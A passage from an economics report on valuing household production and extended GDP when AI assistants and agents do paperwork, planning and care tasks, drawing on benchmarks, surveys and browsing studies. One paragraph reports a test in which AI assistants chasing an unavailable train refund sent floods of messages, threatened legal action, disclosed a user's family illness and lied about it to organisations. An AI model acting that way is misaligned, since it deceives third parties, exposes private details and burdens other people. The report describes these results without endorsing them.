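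A deflator for household use could follow the price of a finished task instead. The draft SNA chapter allows this in one case, when a free product directly replaces one that people used to buy. It leaves out other free products because estimating their effect would take assumptions that are hard to justify. Suppose a household spends $10,000 a year, including $200 for an accountant, and then a free chatbot takes over the tax return, so spending falls to $9,800. If statisticians treat the chatbot as a direct replacement, the cost of the same basket has fallen by 2% and real consumption is unchanged. If they do not, real consumption falls by 2%, although the household still gets its tax return done. Statisticians could reasonably decide either way, because an accountant is responsible for mistakes and a chatbot is not, which arguably makes them different services.

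## What the valuation methods record when AI does the task

Household accounts are meant to cover the work that GDP leaves out, but most of them value that work by the hours people spend on it. As a result, they show households producing less when an AI assistant saves time.

Suppose a household spends 10 hours a week on paperwork such as bills, insurance claims and school forms. It then starts paying a domestic company $5 a week for an AI assistant, which cuts the time to 4 hours with no change in quality. A housekeeper earns $18 an hour. The person who does the paperwork could earn $30 an hour after tax, and a firm would charge $250 a week to take over the whole job. For simplicity, the household pays the $5 out of savings and the person spends the six free hours resting.

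| Per week | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of unpaid administration | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Household value added at replacement cost | $180 | $72 | −$108 |
| Household value added at opportunity cost | $300 | $120 | −$180 |
| Household value added by the output method | $250 | $245 | −$5 |
| AI subscription in ordinary GDP | $0 | $5 | +$5 |

The wage-based methods value the hours at $18 or $30 an hour, depending on the method. The output method subtracts $5 from the $250 for the AI services used in the work. Ordinary GDP rises by $5 because the household buys AI services it did not buy before.

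The $5 should appear only once in extended GDP. With the output method, the household contributes $245 and the AI company and its suppliers contribute $5, so the total for the paperwork is still $250. Adding $5 to the full $250 would count the AI's help twice, because the price of finished paperwork already covers all its inputs. With the wage-based methods, extended GDP falls by $103 at replacement cost and $175 at opportunity cost, even though the household has finished all its paperwork and has six more free hours.

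### Why saved time counts as lost output

A value based on hours doesn't measure how much work gets finished. The AI cut the hours by 60%, so both wage-based values fell by 60%, and the choice of wage affected only the dollar amounts. If the AI did the whole job, the household's value added would be zero even though the paperwork was complete.

Replacement cost can also overstate production. If the AI mishandles an insurance claim and the household needs 12 hours to put everything right, replacement cost rises from $180 to $216, recording 20% more production in a week that went worse. If the household instead keeps working 10 hours and uses the AI to finish two and a half times as much paperwork, replacement cost stays at $180, while the output method gives $620.

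Washing machines posed the same problem earlier, but they cost enough to offset a little of the lost labour in the accounts, whereas an AI assistant costs too little to do so.

The problem affects most household accounts because, Marszalek reports, statisticians have settled on the input method. Payne asks how the accounts should treat someone who uses a washing machine, a robot vacuum cleaner or a robot lawnmower, but leaves the answer to later work. For now, the UN guidance's minimum standard is to assume that the productivity of unpaid work stays constant, because nobody has a good way to measure it. Under that assumption, the drop from 10 hours to 4 counts as a drop in real output as well as in dollar value.

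Coyle and Poquiz describe a similar "paradox of efficiency" in the paid economy. AI can remove scheduling, customer support and other administration that used to add to GDP, so measured output may fall while people become better off. They see this as a known limitation of GDP as a guide to welfare. The problem is broader in household accounts based on hours, which shrink whenever anyone saves time on a chore, whereas the effect lowers GDP only when a paid transaction disappears.

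The $72 still correctly measures the labour the household put in. Anyone studying how unpaid work limits women's careers needs to know that the burden fell from 10 hours to 4, and the hours show this directly. The error is treating the $72 as the value of the services the household received.

The $180 drop at opportunity cost is also close in size to the household's gain of $175, because the person now has six free hours, worth $30 each, in return for $5. Schreyer and Diewert's fuller measure of consumption, which includes leisure, would count those hours at $30 each. Their cost-of-living index would then show the improvement, because the household's paperwork now costs it $125 in time and money instead of $300.

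### Adjusting for productivity

Statisticians could keep the hours and multiply them by a productivity term, much as the US National Academies panel suggested for amateurs who work more slowly than professionals. The person now does 10 hours' worth of paperwork in 4 hours, so the obvious term is 2.5, which again values the work at $180 (4 × $18 × 2.5). Adding the $5 AI subscription would then bring extended GDP to $185, although the paperwork had not changed. To count the AI only once, household value added should be $175, which requires a productivity term of about 2.43.

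That number is harder to find for a whole country. The calculation works here only because the finished paperwork is assumed to be the same. Statisticians who knew how much paperwork households finished could value it directly, without the term.

Researchers can also infer productivity from how people reallocate their time. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses internet browsing data and assumes that AI makes productive online tasks faster. It measures time in effective units, so an hour with AI counts for more than an hour without it, and a household's time budget grows. Whether people then browse more for leisure or get more done depends on how readily they substitute one for the other. This approach doesn't require counting finished tasks, but it covers only time online, and its estimates depend on the model of how people choose.

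### A human or an AI as the replacement

The output method keeps the household's value added at $245 only while the market price stays at $250. If a firm's clerk using AI also needs just four hours, at a cost of $25 an hour, competition might push the price down to $105, and the household's value added would fall to $100. If a company sold an agent that did the whole job for $5, the household's value added would fall to zero. In both cases the household gets as much paperwork done as before, so its value added at the original prices would still be $245, and a price index for the service would record a price cut rather than a loss of output.

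Prices may not fall that smoothly. People with simple paperwork are the most likely to switch to AI, which would leave paid firms with the complicated cases. The average fee could then rise, and statisticians who used it to value everyone's simple paperwork would get too high a figure.

Replacement cost values household work at what it would cost to hire someone to do it, but a household that wants to hand over its paperwork today might use an AI instead. The usual rule is to value unsold services at market prices, regardless of how the seller produces them. By that logic, if an AI can do all the paperwork for $5, a value of $180 is more than anyone needs to pay.

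The logic holds only if the two services are equivalent, and they usually are not for the hours that people still work. People spend the four remaining hours finding documents, making decisions and checking what the AI did, tasks the household would probably give to the AI if it could do them well enough. Pricing these hours at a few cents each would value human work at the cost of a machine that did not do it. The most consistent approach is to value the hours people still work at a human wage, and the finished service at its current market price, whoever supplies it.

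In *LifeVal*, an OpenAI test of how well AI handles consumers' everyday tasks, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) used willingness to pay, rather than time or wages, to decide which tasks matter most. They rejected time because some short or rare tasks, such as choosing health insurance, have large consequences, and wages because many personal tasks have no comparable market wage. They asked Americans to imagine a perfect digital assistant that could give advice and do online tasks but no physical work, and to state the most they would have paid in 2025 for its help with each activity.

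The answers added up to about $1.7 trillion a year across 148 activities. Yang and colleagues found that their ranking of activities only moderately matched wages, household spending and how people feel during each activity, with an R² of about 0.4. They suggest this is partly because wages reflect labour market conditions as well as the value of the work to consumers. This supports the suspicion that a housekeeper's wage is a poor guide to what a finished insurance claim is worth.

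Willingness to pay cannot replace market prices in a household account because it includes consumer surplus. The household in the example might pay up to $180 a week for the assistant (six hours at $30), but it pays $5. The other $175 is consumer surplus, which belongs in a measure of welfare. The United Nations' draft chapter asks countries to value unpaid work in the same way as other non-market production, which means using the prices at which services are sold. The survey also asked about an assistant that never makes mistakes. Fewer than half of its 3,837 respondents passed all the comprehension and attention checks.

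### Agents that work in the background

A time diary records one person's activities through the day. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent at 10 p.m. to compare electricity suppliers and prepare a switch to the cheapest, then goes to bed. The agent works while she sleeps, and she approves the contract over breakfast. Her diary shows sleep and a meal, neither of which counts as production. She may not mention the approval, since it took a minute and she was mainly eating.

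When a diary misses background childcare, interviewers can recover some of the hours by asking, because the parent was there and had to stay. While an agent compares electricity prices, no person gives up any time, so even a perfect diary would show no hours. The agent's running time would be a poor substitute, because software may take four minutes on a task that would take a person three hours, or run all night on a trivial one.

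When one person does two tasks at once, Payne proposes that the accounts count both if a family would have to hire two people to do them, even if this gives the person more than 24 hours of output in a day. A father who cooks while an AI agent disputes the phone bill would otherwise need a cook and a clerk, so the rule seems to count both tasks. In practice the accounts would omit the dispute, because the rule starts from the activities that people report.

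When time spent on household management falls, statisticians cannot tell from time-use diaries whether families are neglecting their paperwork, paying an accountant or using AI. Spending surveys can pick up the accountant's fee, but neither source can distinguish using a free chatbot from neglecting the paperwork.

The problem is worse for rare tasks. According to the United Nations' draft chapter, time-use surveys may be poorly suited to infrequent activities, such as some kinds of volunteering. Tax returns are also infrequent. Yang and colleagues put the American survey's 2024 sample at 7,700 people. If each of them did a tax return on one day of the year, and the interviews were spread evenly, only about 21 would have reported it. A sample that small could not show whether AI had halved the time a tax return takes.

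### What counts as production when software can do it

Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026), in *AI, household time, and productivity*, update the third-person criterion by adding that the work might go to "an algorithm". This makes no difference for paperwork, which an accountant could always have done. It matters more for things that few people would pay a person to do, such as choosing a film, sorting holiday photos or composing a birthday message.

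Payne's working rule is to look for an equivalent service in the labour market, which does not include software. If statisticians counted software as the third person, an activity could become production as soon as an app could do it. Measured household production would then grow even though nobody at home was doing anything new.

The *LifeVal* survey gives an idea of how far this could go. Its respondents would pay an estimated $77 billion a year for digital help with socialising, relaxing and hobbies, and $35 billion for help with sport and exercise. Household accounts treat these activities as leisure or personal care. The assistant would not take over the activities themselves, since AI "cannot sleep for you or eat for you", as Yang and colleagues put it. It can plan a workout, which a trainer could also do for a fee, but the user still has to do the exercise.

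The UN rules already split holidays in this way, but they count the booking only if another person could have achieved the same outcome. That condition will be harder to apply to AI. A friend may value a birthday message less if they learn that software wrote it, however good the wording. Statisticians have tolerated such differences so that they can count childcare. If they did the same for software, almost anything people do with their minds would meet the condition.

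Another difficulty, according to Coyle and colleagues, is that producing and consuming an online service are often the same act. Someone who chats with an AI about dinner may be planning a meal and enjoying the conversation at once.

Requiring the third person to be a human and treating software as a tool would avoid most of these difficulties. The line between production and leisure would then stay in roughly the same place from year to year, and any change in the total would reflect what households do. The accounts would omit services that only software can provide, though most of what AI does with household paperwork has a human equivalent.

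### Counting finished work

Payne prefers the output method for following work that moves between the market and the home, or for building a long series of extended GDP. The output method also gives the most sensible answer in the paperwork example. Its main drawback is that it requires a lot of data. With the input method, an agency can value every type of housework mainly from a time-use survey and a wage survey. The output method may need separate sources for the quantity and the price of each service, so five services could require ten or more sources.

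Paperwork would be one of the harder services to count. Tax agencies and insurers could supply the number of returns and claims, but a week's administration also includes reminders, phone calls and comparing schools. Where no similar service is sold, Payne suggests using the cost of production instead of a price. In the example, that cost is $72 of labour plus $5 of AI, or $77, so the paradox returns for tasks that have no market equivalent.

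Output counts also do not show how a family divides the work, so agencies would still need diaries. In the paperwork example, replacement cost and the output method differ by $70 without AI and by $173 with it, although every figure is accurate. Reconciling the two, as the UN guidance recommends, would remove the evidence that a machine did part of the work. Publishing both and explaining the gap would be more useful.

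### Asking about AI in time diaries

*Counting AI* (2026), a plan by the Washington think tank Brookings for measuring AI in American statistics, makes households one of its four priorities for reforming the national accounts. It recommends satellite accounts that would include a house cleaned faster or a calendar that AI manages. It also recommends expanding the American Time Use Survey to measure the time that AI saves, so that statisticians could value those hours much as they do with replacement cost. In the example, the six saved hours are worth $108 at a housekeeper's wage. Adding that amount to the $72 and subtracting the subscription gives $175, the same as the correct productivity term.

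People can report what they did yesterday, but to report time saved they have to estimate what they would have done without AI. A household that never used to challenge its phone bill and now has an AI challenge it every month has saved no time, though it may well report that it has. The estimate also gets harder as people get used to AI, and someone who has always used it for paperwork can only guess how long it would take by hand.

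Surveys could more easily ask whether software did part of a task, and whether it finished anything while the person was busy with something else. The EU's 2018 guidelines for time-use surveys already include a diary field for information and communication technology. A record of the device someone used doesn't show how much of the work the software did, so the field would need a follow-up question.

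Adding questions to diaries has drawbacks. Payne notes that diaries are expensive, that most rich countries have collected them only every 5 to 10 years, and that the burden on respondents leads some to drop out. If busy people are the most likely both to refuse and to delegate chores to AI, a longer diary could lose the people it most needs to include. New questions can also make results harder to compare with earlier years, as the American survey's extra question about childcare may have done.

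### Treating AI as household equipment

Brookings, citing Coyle, accepts that valuing unpaid work by hours of human labour no longer works once machines replace that labour. It suggests treating AI devices in the home as household capital and measuring the services they provide. A laptop or home robot would then count as an investment, as a washing machine already does in extended accounts, and an AI subscription would count as an input, like groceries.

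The American account leaves out personal computers, but it could count half their value, as it does for cars. Suppose the household's laptop is worth $1,000 and costs 30% of its value a year in depreciation and forgone interest. Counting half of that cost would add $150 a year, or about $3 a week, raising household value added from $72 to $75. This recovers very little of the $108 that was lost. Moving the $5 subscription from consumption to inputs would not raise value added.

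The repair recovers more of the loss when the machine is expensive. A $20,000 robot that lasts five years costs $4,000 a year in wear and, at 5%, another $1,000 in forgone interest, or about $96 a week. If it replaces ten hours of cleaning a week that used to be valued at $180, the repair recovers more than half of the loss. Because the method values a machine's work at what the machine costs, it recovers little for cheap software and nothing for a free chatbot.

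Coyle and Poquiz expect capital to account for a growing share of value added at home and want statisticians to develop dedicated measures of household capital and household productivity. Judging by the arithmetic, statisticians would probably need the two together. Bridgman calls hours the most important factor in the American account and rates the data on them as high quality, but those data are less useful when people do less of the work.

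### Using AI companies' own data

AI companies know more than statistical agencies about which tasks people delegate to AI. Coyle and Poquiz propose partnerships in which technology firms would share anonymised data, and they list app and smart-device logs as possible sources on household activity. Brookings proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index based on the tokens or queries that providers already meter. Providers would convert these counts into a common unit and remove personal details before sharing totals, under standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could set.

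That index would group usage by the customer's industry and region, but households don't belong to an industry. Adding a line for personal accounts would help, but people use personal accounts for paid work and office accounts for their own errands. Tokens also measure the amount of text, not the value of the result, so a long conversation about films can use more tokens than completing an insurance form.

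Sorting conversations by topic would bring the data closer to household production. Coyle and colleagues compare Google's ATLAS data, which show what people discuss with its Gemini assistant, with the share of time Americans spend on each activity. Education, household management and access to services such as banking take up a larger share of Gemini conversations than of people's time, while cooking and housework take up a smaller share. They regard the data as a timely way to follow changes that appear slowly in time-use surveys.

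Both figures are shares, so comparing them does not measure how many hours AI replaced or how many tasks it finished. A large share of conversations about government forms may mean that AI fills them in well, or that people need many attempts. The data also cover only one company's users, and an agent that works for hours on a single instruction may count as one conversation. For now, the data may be most useful for helping statisticians decide which tasks to ask about in the next diary and which finished services are worth counting.

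## How much household work AI does and what it is worth

Nobody has yet counted the hours of household work that AI does. Researchers have instead sorted the conversations people have with chatbots, followed what families do on their computers, asked people how much money they would take to give AI up, and tested whether AI agents can finish everyday tasks. This work has produced two estimates for the United States. One is about $100 billion a year for time saved at home, which depends on a guess about time. The other is $183 billion a year for the benefit to everyone who uses AI, which includes much besides housework.

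### What people ask AI about at home

Google has published the kind of company data that statisticians want. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products between 6 and 19 April 2026. Software removed personal details, separated work from everything else, summarised the conversations and grouped similar ones. It then matched each non-work group to an activity code from the American Time Use Survey, which statisticians use to count unpaid hours. The analysis of home use covers about 10 million of these conversations, from the Gemini app and from AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine.

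Only 13.5% of these conversations concerned paid work, but most of the rest were not household production either. Leisure and socialising made up 26.4% of all conversations and education 20.7%, and both fail the third-person criterion, as does most of the 9% on personal care. Household activities (11%), shopping (5.2%) and dealing with professional services such as banks and doctors (4.8%) come closest to household production, and together they made up about a fifth of all conversations.

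For the United States, Iscenko and colleagues divided each activity's share of non-work conversations by its share of the time Americans spend awake and not working:

| Activity | Share of conversations compared with share of time |
|---|---|
| Government services and civic obligations | Almost 20 times as large |
| Professional and personal care services | More than 7 times |
| Education | 5.8 times |
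| Shopping | Nearly 3 times |
| Household activities | About equal |
| Eating and drinking | About one-eighteenth |

Caring for household members is also under-represented. Household activities are roughly in balance overall, but cleaning, laundry and cooking are among the ten most under-represented activities in the whole survey, while repairing appliances and vehicles is among the most over-represented. When people ask about chores, they mostly want help planning them.

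The twentyfold figure for government services is high because people spend so little time on them on an average day that a modest number of conversations produces a large ratio. The figure still fits the idea that people turn to AI for paperwork they find difficult. Obtaining licences and paying taxes, fines or fees were the most common topics, and about half of the conversations took place outside office hours.

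Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that their data on conversations do not show whether users reached their goal or saved any time. Google is studying its own product, and outsiders cannot check how its software sorted the conversations because only a small team has access to the data. The sorting is least certain for narrow categories, which include many individual chores.

Household work was also a small part of how people used Microsoft's free chatbot. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) classified 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with the chatbot between April and September 2024. Household production and personal care together were the main use for fewer than 10% of users. This figure counts people by their most common use, so it should be lower than the share of conversations about these topics. The sample also included at most 250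 people from each of 227 countries, which gives small and poor countries a lot of weight, and household use was more common in richer countries.

### From 30 minutes a week to $100 billion

The $100 billion comes from Iscenko and colleagues, who calculate what AI would be worth to American households if it saved them an average of 30 minutes a week. The method is replacement cost applied to the saved time:

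*value per year = hours saved per week × 52 × hourly wage × number of adults*

They start from 17.8 hours a week, the average time Americans spend on cooking, shopping, housework, childcare, gardening, odd jobs and maintenance. For the wage they use $12.02 an hour, a figure from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. A saving of 0.5% is then worth $56 a year per person and $14.9 billion for the country, which implies about 266 million adults. The same inputs give a value for 30 minutes:

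| Assumed saving | Minutes per week | Value per adult per year | National total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | $56 | $15 billion |
| 2% | 21 | $223 | $59 billion |
| 2.8% | 30 | $313 | $83 billion |
| 5% | 53 | $556 | $149 billion |

Thirty minutes a week therefore comes to about $83 billion, not $100 billion. Reaching $100 billion would take either 36 minutes a week or a wage of about $14.50 an hour. The $12.02 wage leaves out five years of inflation, which may explain the difference. At the roughly $19 an hour implied by the GAO estimate, the same half hour would be worth $131 billion. Even $100 billion is less than 2% of GAO's total for unpaid household work, which is at least $5.6 trillion.

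The wage affects the estimate less than the 30 minutes, a figure Iscenko and colleagues assumed because they found no reliable data on how much time AI saves at home. They call their range of 0.5% to 5% conservative because the few published estimates for particular tasks are much higher. It still gives values from $15 billion to $149 billion, and the conversation data don't show where in that range the true value lies.

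The average also covers adults who never use AI. If 56% of adults use it, as in the United States in late 2025, users would have to save an average of about 54 minutes a week to bring the overall average up to 30. AI may also improve results without saving time. If a parent spends as long as before planning the week's menus but ends up with healthier ones, this calculation values the improvement at zero.

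### Evidence from browsing records

The best evidence that AI has changed how families spend their time comes from records of what they do online on their home computers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, by Michael Blank, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, uses such records from over 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. The households had agreed to let Comscore, a media measurement company, track all of this activity in return for free software and similar rewards. The records cover the same families before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

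Comparing households that use ChatGPT with households that do not would be misleading, because something else, such as a job loss, may lead a household both to start using ChatGPT and to spend more time online. Blank and colleagues therefore used each household's browsing in 2021 as an instrument, meaning something that makes a household more likely to adopt ChatGPT but does not otherwise affect how its browsing changes. Language models rated how much the activities on each website overlapped with what a chatbot can do, and households that spent more of their browsing time on high-overlap sites counted as more exposed. One standard deviation more exposure made a household 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024.

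Households that adopted ChatGPT because of this exposure spent about four and a half times as long on leisure sites as they otherwise would have. Leisure's share of their browsing rose by about 30 percentage points. The time they spent on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, did not change. They spent less time on search engines and news sites. They mostly used ChatGPT during productive activities, judging by the sites they visited in the half hour around each use.

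An effect that large deserves some suspicion. The method divides the difference in browsing between more and less exposed households by their difference in adoption, and dividing by 2.5 percentage points multiplies the browsing difference by 40. On these figures, one standard deviation of exposure goes with only about 4% more leisure browsing, and if something else caused half of that 4%, half of the estimated effect would disappear. The pandemic could be such a cause, because a family with children studying at home in 2021 would have looked highly exposed and might have shifted towards leisure sites once school was back to normal. Blank and colleagues reduce this risk, but do not remove it, by comparing households of similar age and income in the same region and controlling for the general mix of sites they visited.

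### Turning browsing time into productivity

The browsing records show how long people spent on a task but not what they finished. To estimate what they finished, Blank and colleagues use a model of how households divide their time. The model requires an estimate of how people normally split extra time online between leisure and productive sites. The researchers estimate this split from how browsing changes with local rainfall, because people browse more when it rains.

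Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rainy week raises leisure browsing by 12% and productive browsing by 6%. A household then adopts ChatGPT, and its leisure browsing rises by 12% while its productive browsing stays the same. The rainy-week pattern suggests that a household with that much more leisure would also want to get more productive work done. Under the model, the household did get more done in the same number of hours, because ChatGPT let it do more per hour.

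With the real data, the preferred version of the model gives an efficiency gain of 76% to 176%. People can do in an hour of productive browsing with ChatGPT what used to take 1.8 to 2.8 hours, so the same task takes 43% to 64% less time. Workplace experiments have found smaller gains, about 25% to 56%. Blank and colleagues suggest that the gains are larger at home because people are often novices at household tasks, and because one question to a chatbot can replace a search across many sites.

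The gain is inferred from the model, and other explanations fit the same records. Since productive browsing did not fall, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced activities outside the records, such as television, phone use or chores away from the computer. A family that moved its evening entertainment from the phone to the laptop would look much like one that had become more productive. Rain also probably changes browsing by far less than the fourfold increase the model is used to explain, which makes the comparison less reliable.

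"Productive" here includes education and job searches, which do not count as household production in household accounts, so the 76% to 176% cannot be applied to the hours in a satellite account. The browsing records also leave out phones, tablets and everything people do offline, and they stop at the end of 2024, before assistants could reliably operate websites for users. Later models may save more time, or may save it in ways that browsing records would not show, because the agent does the browsing.

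The study allows a rough check on Google's figure of 30 minutes a week. If AI cuts the time for a task by 43% to 64%, a person saves half an hour a week by using it on tasks that used to take between 47 and 70 minutes. That is a plausible amount of shopping research and paperwork for a regular user, but a lot for an average that includes people who do not use AI. Blank and colleagues found that younger and richer households were adopting ChatGPT faster than others and that the gap was widening.

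### What people would accept to give AI up

Economists can also ask users directly what AI is worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked Americans who use AI whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw a single offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. One answer says little about one person, but the share who refuse each offer traces out a demand curve. Collis presented the curve from an earlier round of the experiment:

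| Offer for one month without AI | Share who would keep AI |
|---|---|
| $1 | 56% |
| $3 | 51% |
| $7 | 47% |
| $20 | 42% |
| $55 | 28% |
| $150 | 28% |
| $400 | 12% |

The median value is the offer that half of users would accept to give up AI, about $3. The mean is the area under the curve, found by adding up the share of users who would still refuse at each successive dollar. It is much higher, at $98 a month, because a minority would refuse very large sums. Both figures measure consumer surplus, since a person who gives up AI also stops paying any subscription fee.

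By March 2026 the mean value per user had risen to $124.50 a month and the median to about $11. With 115 million users aged 18 to 64, the mean implies a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a Stanford web page that updates the paper's results, gives the newest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the growth since March came from more people using AI.

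A small group accounts for much of the total. In the March survey, 12% of users refused $500 to give up AI for a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted each of them at $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. If every user valued AI at the median, the yearly surplus would be about $16 billion. The mean is the right figure for a national total, but it depends heavily on whether people who turned down a hypothetical $500 would also turn down real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name this as a weakness of the method. They also give reasons the figure could be too low, including the $500 cap and the possibility that people would want more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month.

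The $183 billion surplus covers everything people do with AI. Nearly half of the March respondents used it for work, and those who did valued it more highly. Others used it to study or to chat for fun. Respondents valued all their uses together, so the results can't show how much of the surplus comes from household work, such as filing an insurance claim.

### Why the estimates cannot be added

Google's $100 billion and the $183 billion overlap, so they can't be added together. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot to save two hours of paperwork a month, worth $24 at the wage used in Google's estimate, and also enjoys talking to it about books. She would want $40 to give it up for a month, $24 for the lost time and $16 for the conversations. Adding the $24 to the $40 would count her two hours twice.

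| Estimate | What it measures | Household work's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| $83–100 billion a year (Google) | An assumed saving of time, priced at a wage | All of it |
| 76–176% (browsing records) | Faster online tasks, inferred from a model | Some, alongside study and job searches |
| $183 billion a year (choice experiments) | Everything that users get from AI beyond what they pay | Unknown |
| $1.7 trillion a year (OpenAI's survey) | What people would pay for a perfect assistant | About half |

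The efficiency gain is a percentage and has no dollar value by itself. Combined with the number of hours people spend on such tasks, it could replace the assumption in Google's formula, so it is an input to the first estimate rather than a separate benefit. The $1.7 trillion is an upper limit on what a faultless assistant might be worth, and $834 billion of it falls under household activities and caring for others. No such assistant exists, but it would also do everything that real ones already do, so its value overlaps with theirs.

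Iscenko and colleagues say their figures are "not completely out of line" with the $172 billion surplus. That is weak support, because a range as wide as theirs would be roughly in line with many totals, and because time saved at home should be only one part of the surplus. The money that users pay can be added to the surplus, since the two together make up the full value of AI to them. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025, about a twelfth of the surplus in the United States alone.

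### What AI agents can finish

Using the output method requires knowing which tasks AI can complete from start to finish. *LifeVal*, the OpenAI test whose survey produced the $1.7 trillion figure, was designed to measure this. Yang and colleagues hired people to write 169 tasks from their own lives, such as finding a kindergarten or applying for food assistance. They had to have done the task several times and lived with the results for over a year. Each writer also supplied the personal information the task required, including real conversations with ChatGPT, and criteria for grading the AI's work.

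The model works in a simulated environment with email, websites and files. An automated grader checks each criterion and gives credit only for actions the model took. For example, it checks that a form was sent instead of relying on the model's report. A model scores zero if it gets into the simulation's internal controls to complete the task.

Scores rose quickly and then levelled off. 박 (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, a post on a Korean developers' forum, extracted them from OpenAI's charts:

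| Model | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

Another test gave a similar baseline. In December 2025, the best of ten models scored 56.1% on the shopping, food, gaming and DIY tasks in *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025).

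GPT-6 Astra's average score of 80.6% includes partial credit, so a model could earn it by doing most of every task and completing few. A meal plan that meets 80% of the criteria is still useful, but a benefits application with a wrong income figure may be worse than none. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, reports that OpenAI's published examples include scores of 93.1% for finding a kindergarten and 90.4% for planning meals for a parent with diabetes.

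The most persistent mistake across all the models was giving wrong information or advice, often because the model missed a fact in the user's earlier conversations. The models met a third of the criteria that depended on a fact mentioned only in those conversations, and 56% of those that depended on a fact the user had written into the background notes for the task. A household that wants good results therefore still has to explain its circumstances and check the work. GPT-6 Astra was also more likely than earlier models to leave a required action undone or report that it could not verify something, which Yang and colleagues connect with its greater caution. This leaves more of the task for a person to do.

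The results call for some care because OpenAI wrote the test, used it for a year to decide what to improve, and grades it with its own GPT-5.6. The grading seems sound, since people who marked 30 of the results gave an average of 83.6%, against the model's 84.2%. The bigger concern is that, because OpenAI spent a year working on these kinds of task, its models should do better on them than on the ones it left out. The tasks also reflect American life, and the test covers only OpenAI's models.

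Running costs limit which chores are worth handing to AI. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% at an estimated $9.65 per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra scored 82.5% at $20.04. If time is valued at $19 an hour, an attempt has to save the user about half an hour with GPT-5.6, or just over an hour with GPT-6 Astra, to be worth the money, before counting the time spent checking the work. Most households pay a flat subscription or nothing, so someone else bears the cost of each attempt.

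Agents are also getting faster. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of general computer tasks, taking about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The demonstrations include searching for a paediatrician, booking an appointment at a vehicle licensing office and filling in Form 1040, the main American income tax return. An agent that takes 40 minutes to fill in a form still saves its user time if the user can do something else meanwhile. These figures show what the agents can do, but neither they nor *LifeVal* show how many families use them for such jobs.

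### When an agent makes work for other people

AI work that benefits a household can create extra work for other people. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) had six AI assistants try to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day limit for claims had passed. The assistants could read live websites, but the testers intercepted every outgoing message and simulated the replies. Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 50 of them to an MP's office. Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the user's mother's illness and falsely blamed it for the late claim. Three of the assistants threatened to go to court.

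None of the estimates of AI's value at home subtracts this kind of cost. The user of such an assistant spends a minute giving an instruction and saves hours of letter writing, which a choice experiment would count as a benefit. Clerks and caseworkers would spend paid time reading the letters. If they used AI to answer, the exchange might use few resources on either side, but an account that counted each letter as output would record a great deal of production even though the refund was never available.

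### Physical chores and robots

Nearly all of this evidence concerns work that a person can do at a screen, but most household production can't be done that way. Cooking and housework alone made up 43% of value added in the American household account for 2024. AI can plan a dinner or suggest how to remove a stain, but a person still has to cook and do the laundry. The perfect assistant that Yang and colleagues described did no physical work, the choice experiments were about chatbots, and the browsing records cover only computers. None of these figures include the value of robots that vacuum or mow the lawn.

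Iscenko and colleagues cite a 2023 forecast by Hertog and colleagues that automation, including robotics, could in the near future save 50–60% of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work. That would be 9 to 11 of the 17.8 hours a week in Google's calculation, or about 20 times the 30 minutes assumed for chatbots. At the same $12.02 wage, the time saved would be worth $1.5 to $1.8 trillion a year. Google's software classified about 82% of the detailed activities in the American time-use survey as impossible to automate with current technology, although these include leisure and personal care, which people generally wouldn't want a machine to take over.

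Method alone cannot explain the gap between the two figures, because one is an estimate of what machines might do and the other of what they can do now. Robots would also be easier to find in the statistics than chatbots are. Their purchase would appear in household spending, and time diaries already record cleaning and cooking well, so they would capture the hours saved.

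## Care work and its special measurement problems

Care is harder to value than cleaning or paperwork because part of the work is being present, and part of its worth can depend on who does it. Care also combines tasks that AI affects very differently. *Family Caregivers Account for $1 Trillion in Essential Care*, an article from AARP, the American association for people over 50, describes Lisa Tschudi, who has looked after her daughter Oriana in southern Oregon for more than 20 years. Oriana is a young adult with intellectual disabilities. Her parents provide direct care by feeding her and helping her in and out of her wheelchair. They also supervise her, because she cannot be alone, and handle care administration, such as making appointments and coordinating several medicines and therapies.

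### What AI can take over

AI assistants are most useful for the administrative part of care, which happens largely on screens. In OpenAI's 2026 LifeVal tests, they did well at finding a kindergarten and planning a diabetic parent's meals. But their tendency to miss facts from earlier conversations matters more in care than in most household work, because the missed fact could easily be an allergy or a changed dose. A family that lets an AI keep the list of medicines still has to check it.

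Devices can do part of the supervision. A baby monitor, a fall detector or a camera with software that recognises a person on the floor can detect trouble and send an alert, but somebody has to be close enough to respond. A parent can work in the garden with a monitor on in a sleeping baby's room, but an alert that a toddler has reached the top of the stairs may come too late. The device usually lets the carer move further away while staying on duty.

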